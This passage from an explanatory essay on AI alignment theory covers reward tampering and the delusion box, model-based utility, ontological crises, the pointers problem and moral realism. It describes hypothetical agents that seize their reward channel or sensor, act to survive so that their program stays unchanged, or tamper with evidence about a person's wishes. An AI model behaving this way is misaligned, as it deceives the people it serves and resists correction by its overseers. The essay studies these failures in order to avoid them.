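If r̄ is 0.5, that happens when p reaches about 67%, and the agent can become almost certain by exploring. (Ring and Orseau present most of their claims as arguments, not proofs. Yudkowsky had argued earlier, according to *Delusion Box*, that AIXI would seize control of its reward channel.)

An agent in a delusion box may not be harmless, because it still has a reward to protect. Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can rewrite the agent's code. They argue that, in a simplified case, the ideal reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because it keeps its perfect reward as long as nobody changes its program.

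### Scoring predicted states of the world

The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box, but few designers want a machine that cares only about learning. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposes a more general remedy, which is to define the agent's utility by its model of the world instead of by its inputs. He took the idea from his feelings about his dogs. They are out of sight as he writes, and since he can't hear them, he believes they are resting in the kitchen. He cares whether they are happy, and he judges this from a mental picture of them inferred from past observations. Watching a film in the evening changes his picture of the story but not of the dogs.

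His agent first learns a model q from its history h of actions and observations. It then computes

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

where z is a possible history of the model's hidden states, and u_q is how much the agent values that history. For the dogs, one z has them asleep in the kitchen and another has them out on the road.

One of Hibbard's examples has a hidden state, which we can picture as a switch behind a wall. The switch keeps its position for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next position. It can predict three out of four steps correctly and guess right on half of the rest, so its average score is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. It also has a delusion box that lets it control what its sensor displays. For comparison, the table adds an agent that scores 1 whenever the *display* matches its prediction.

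| What the agent scores | Average if it leaves the sensor alone | Average if it controls the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| The display | 0.875 | 1 |
| The switch, according to its model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

The first agent can make all its predictions come true by setting the display to match them. The second needs the sensor to find out where the switch is, so if it took over the sensor, it could only guess. This gives it a reason to leave the sensor alone, but only while it has more to find out. If the switch followed a fixed pattern that the agent had already learned, a false display would neither help nor hurt its predictions.

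An agent might also get round a demanding goal by giving itself an easier one, but it has no reason to if it judges the change by its present goal. Suppose a machine that values people's health could rewrite itself to value a high number on a screen. The rewritten machine would be satisfied because the number was high, but the people would be ill, so the machine deciding now would judge that future to be bad. Hibbard proves that an agent which compares futures by its present utility function won't change that function, provided that it discounts the future at a constant rate, nothing in its environment can read or alter its program, and it changes itself only for a strict improvement. The same reasoning applies if the designers got the goal wrong, so a robot that values approaching bridges would have no reason of its own to remove the bonus for doing so.

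Hibbard supports his claim about delusion with examples rather than a general theorem, and the approach relies on an accurate model. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he points out that bad models cause simpler disasters than wireheading, such as shooting oneself with a pistol mistaken for a hair dryer.

An agent that is still learning its goal can also shift the evidence towards utility functions that are easier to satisfy, a problem that *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes from direct wireheading. Suppose a robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want a simple meal, which it can always cook, or an elaborate one, which it manages one time in five. Cooking the meal she wants is worth 1. If the robot learns honestly which she wants, its expected score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. If it tampers with the evidence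 so that it becomes sure she wants the simple meal, it will later give itself a perfect score, but by its present beliefs that plan is worth only 0.5, because she is equally likely to want the elaborate meal. The robot will therefore learn honestly if it judges plans by its present beliefs about her wishes, but not if it judges them by the beliefs it will have after tampering.

### When the agent replaces its ontology

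A designer needs words or symbols for the things in the world to write a goal about them. An agent's ontology is its set of objects and categories, which can change as the agent learns. Hibbard's agents receive a specification, such as a description of a person whose health they should protect, and search their learned model for a match. He acknowledges that they may find no match or several.

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) says an agent faces an ontological crisis when its goal no longer fits its picture of the world. For example, a machine might have to keep a room at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms, and then adopt quantum physics, in which atoms are no longer basic or even clearly defined objects. The designers could avoid the crisis by stating the goal in terms of the machine's sensory inputs, which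 it has under any theory of physics, but then it would have a reason to use a delusion box, which would let it alter those inputs directly.

De Blanc instead proposes translating the goal. In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. A computer search looks for the translation between the two models that lets each best reproduce the other's predictions about movements and observations. In the best of ten runs, the ends matched the ends, the new second cell matched the old second, and the new fourth matched the old third. The new middle cell matched the old second and third with a probability of about half each. The agent's goal therefore still picks out the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

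A slightly different goal shows how much the translation can decide. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four cells. De Blanc's translation would give the fourth of the five cells a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5. But the middle cell is now the third from the left. Whether the agent wanted to be three cells from the left or next to the right-hand end made no difference in the old corridor, so nothing in its goal determines which it should want in the new one. (De Blanc himself calls his method ad hoc, and it would take too much computing for large ontologies.)

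The article *ontology identification* considers an agent with a goal that seems simpler, to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. In diamond, each carbon atom bonds to four others. Suppose the designers know about atoms but not what they are made of. They represent carbon atoms as type-6 objects and tell the agent to maximise the number of type-6 objects attached to four other type-6 objects. They also limit it to theories in which atoms are the basic ingredients of the universe.

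Experiments then reveal nuclear and quantum physics. Common sense suggests that the agent should redefine carbon as nuclei with six protons and carry on, but its designers have given it no theory that includes protons. The simplest explanation it can still consider is that an enormous computer, made of indivisible atoms, simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to maximise the diamonds in the universe around that imaginary computer, with effects on our own universe that are hard to predict.

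According to the article, an agent that gives zero probability to every universe without indivisible atoms acts exactly like one that thinks such universes are possible but values all their outcomes equally. An observer could not tell from the agent's behaviour whether its designers had restricted its beliefs or its values.

An agent that could consider the right theory would still have to decide what its goal covers. Most carbon nuclei contain six neutrons, but those of carbon-14 contain eight. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds, so a diamond made of it would look and cut like any other. The old goal doesn't specify whether such a diamond counts, because nobody who wrote it knew about neutrons. People face a similar question about chimpanzees once they think of a person as a collection of parts and abilities rather than an indivisible thing. Chimpanzees have only some of these, and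 deciding which matter is partly a moral decision. The agent could ask its programmers, as long as it can still recognise them under its new physics.

The problem could arise well before an agent revises its physics. A practical agent would represent an aeroplane using wings for one calculation and molecules for another, rather than modelling every atom. It might also find a more efficient way to represent diamonds before it discovered anything new about matter.

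### The pointers problem

De Blanc's agent had to connect its goal with its own later picture of the world, but a machine that serves people has to connect their goals with its picture. The alignment researcher John Wentworth described this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* in 2020. People mostly value things they infer rather than sense directly, such as trees or other people's happiness. Statisticians call these latent variables. Someone can value the happiness of a stranger she will never meet or influence, so her choices may not reveal that she values it. She also wants the stranger to be happy, not just seem happy to her.

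Suppose a machine shows a person pictures from several possible worlds, some with a mass killing under way in a distant country, and asks her to rank them. If a world's pictures include a news photograph of the graves, she will rank it low, but otherwise she won't know about the killing. The machine may learn that she prefers such things to stay out of the news. In effect, it would be using her eyes as the sensor in a delusion box. Asking her to rank the machine's plans instead helps only if she can predict their effects. Some plans may depend on concepts she doesn't have, just as a medieval farmer had no concept of genetic engineering.

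Satisfying her values as they apply to the real world solves the problem only if they apply to it. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. A machine that plans with her picture of the world will make bad predictions, but its own picture contains no ghosts, so her goal has nothing to refer to. The traveller who asked for the cancelled train was easier to help, because the meeting she wanted to reach existed.

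Most cases are probably less hopeless. Wentworth points out that a tree is a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and that studying one helps to predict the next. Even a machine with a very different picture of the world would have good reason to notice the pattern. But we have no general way to tell which human concepts correspond to something in the world, and what they correspond to.

Abram Demski, whose earlier posts had given the problem its name, replied that nobody should settle these correspondences from outside, because how a person should revise a value depends partly on what that person wants. A widow might light a lamp every night to please her husband's ghost. If she became convinced there were no ghosts, she might stop, or keep the lamp as a memorial, or spend the evenings with his living relatives. Knowing all of physics wouldn't be enough for a machine to work out which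 of these she should do.

Demski also concludes that designers have to teach machines how people want them to form beliefs, as well as what people value. This fits badly with the usual plan of combining human values with a machine's superior knowledge. If a machine has a person's exact utility function but believes that the moon is made of blue cheese, she has no reason to trust its plans. And if she does trust the way a machine learned its beliefs, another machine that started from her own standards of evidence would come to trust those beliefs too. Demski wants machines to use the standards that people would endorse on reflection, not to copy human errors. This seems right, but it leads back to the difficulty with Harsanyi's informed preferences, because someone still has to decide which reflection counts.

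### What makes something a map

So far the agents have come with labels showing which part was the model and which was the goal. Real systems don't come with these labels, and the map and territory comparison doesn't supply them. A map is also an object in the territory, as AI Alignment Forum notes. Sally's belief and her wish to find the marble are both patterns in her brain, distinct from the marble itself, so knowing that a state is distinct from the world doesn't show whether it is a belief or a desire. The mathematical form doesn't settle this either, since active inference writes preferences as expectations.

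According to teleosemantics, a theory of meaning, a thing is a map of whatever some process has optimised it to reflect accurately. Resemblance isn't enough, since a round grey rock may look like the moon without representing it. Correlation isn't enough either, because it is symmetric. A thermometer's reading and the temperature carry equal information about each other, but the reading represents the temperature because the thermometer was built to make its reading follow the temperature, and not the reverse.

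The theory also allows for thoroughly false maps. A blindfolded woman in Paris believes she is in London and has a detailed picture of the streets around her. Her picture fits London better than Paris, but it is still a false picture of where she is, because she formed it to keep track of her surroundings.

A thermostat contains two numbers, a reading and a setting, which have opposite directions of fit. When the room is at 20 degrees, both may be 20, and you can't tell from the numbers alone which is the map. According to teleosemantics, the reading is the map because the manufacturer calibrated it to match the room.

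The thermostat's setting may also be a map, in this case of the owner's preferences. If she turns the dial whenever she feels cold, the setting comes to represent what she finds comfortable, while also serving as the heating's goal. It should change in response to evidence about her, but not evidence about the room. A reward function that a machine learns from human feedback has the same two roles, so there is no single answer to whether it is a belief or a value. We have to specify what it is a belief about.

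One objection to teleosemantics is that it explains the meaning of one thing by the purposes of whoever shaped it, and those purposes need explaining too. Its defenders answer that some optimisation, such as natural selection, involves no mind. That avoids the regress, but it is harder to say what the components of a trained network mean, because training adjusts them together to improve an overall score. Suppose a robot learns to stay away from cliffs, and one of its components always places the edge a metre closer than it is. Falls lower the robot's score far more than false alarms do, so the error improves the score. Training has fitted the component partly to the distance and partly to the penalty for falling. An observer could describe it as a mistaken belief or as an accurate belief combined with caution. Traders similarly build a dislike of losses into their probabilities.

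*The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion* objects to the whole comparison, arguing that it implies a correspondence theory of truth, in which beliefs are true by matching reality, and brings in needless metaphysical assumptions. Little of the case for Hibbard's design depends on such a theory. As Yudkowsky notes, one can avoid the word "truth" in any particular case and say only that the AI had stored "day" and that it was night. An agent that takes over its sensor will guess the switch correctly half the time, whether or not the correspondence theory is right.

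### Whether there are facts about value

The woman with a sister on Mars has a goal that concerns the world. Whether anything in the world makes it the *right* goal is a separate question. Moral realists think something does. In their view, "cruelty is wrong" is true or false whatever anyone thinks of it, so moral opinions belong on the map alongside opinions about marbles. They can point out that people give reasons in moral arguments, change their minds, and regard the abolition of slavery as more than a change of taste.

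Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts. Two people who disagree about a tree can go and look at it, but they have nowhere to look for the wrongness of cruelty. If people mostly agree that cruelty is wrong, evolution and upbringing seem to explain why, without moral facts. Some anti-realists conclude that people who make moral claims are trying to describe such facts and always fail, like people who make claims about ghosts. Others think that moral claims express attitudes or commitments instead of describing anything.

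Both realists and anti-realists can find support in Yudkowsky's essay. The colony ship shows that a claim can be true even if no observation could test it, so realists needn't produce an experiment that detects wrongness. Anti-realists can answer that we believe the ship survives because this follows from laws physicists have tested elsewhere, and that nobody has tested any such laws about wrongness. Yudkowsky also imagines students who learn from a professor that a novelist is "post-utopian". They can repeat this in exams and argue about it even if the word connects to nothing outside the classroom. Anti-realists may suspect that some moral disputes are like this, but realists can reply that people who call an act cruel are responding to something, usually someone's pain.

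Some realists go further and identify goodness with a natural property, such as whatever helps people flourish. They may compare this to the discovery that carbon is the element with six protons. Anti-realists will think it is more like the decision about carbon-14, where all the facts are known but someone still has to choose what to count.

The dispute affects what designers can hope for. If the realists are right, a machine might discover moral facts that people have missed, just as it might discover facts about chemistry. It might also know these facts and not be motivated by them, unless, as some realists believe, any rational agent who recognised them would have a reason to act on them. If the anti-realists are right, a machine could discover at most what different people value and what they would value on reflection. Where those people disagreed, designers would have to choose between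 their values, with no further fact to settle the choice.
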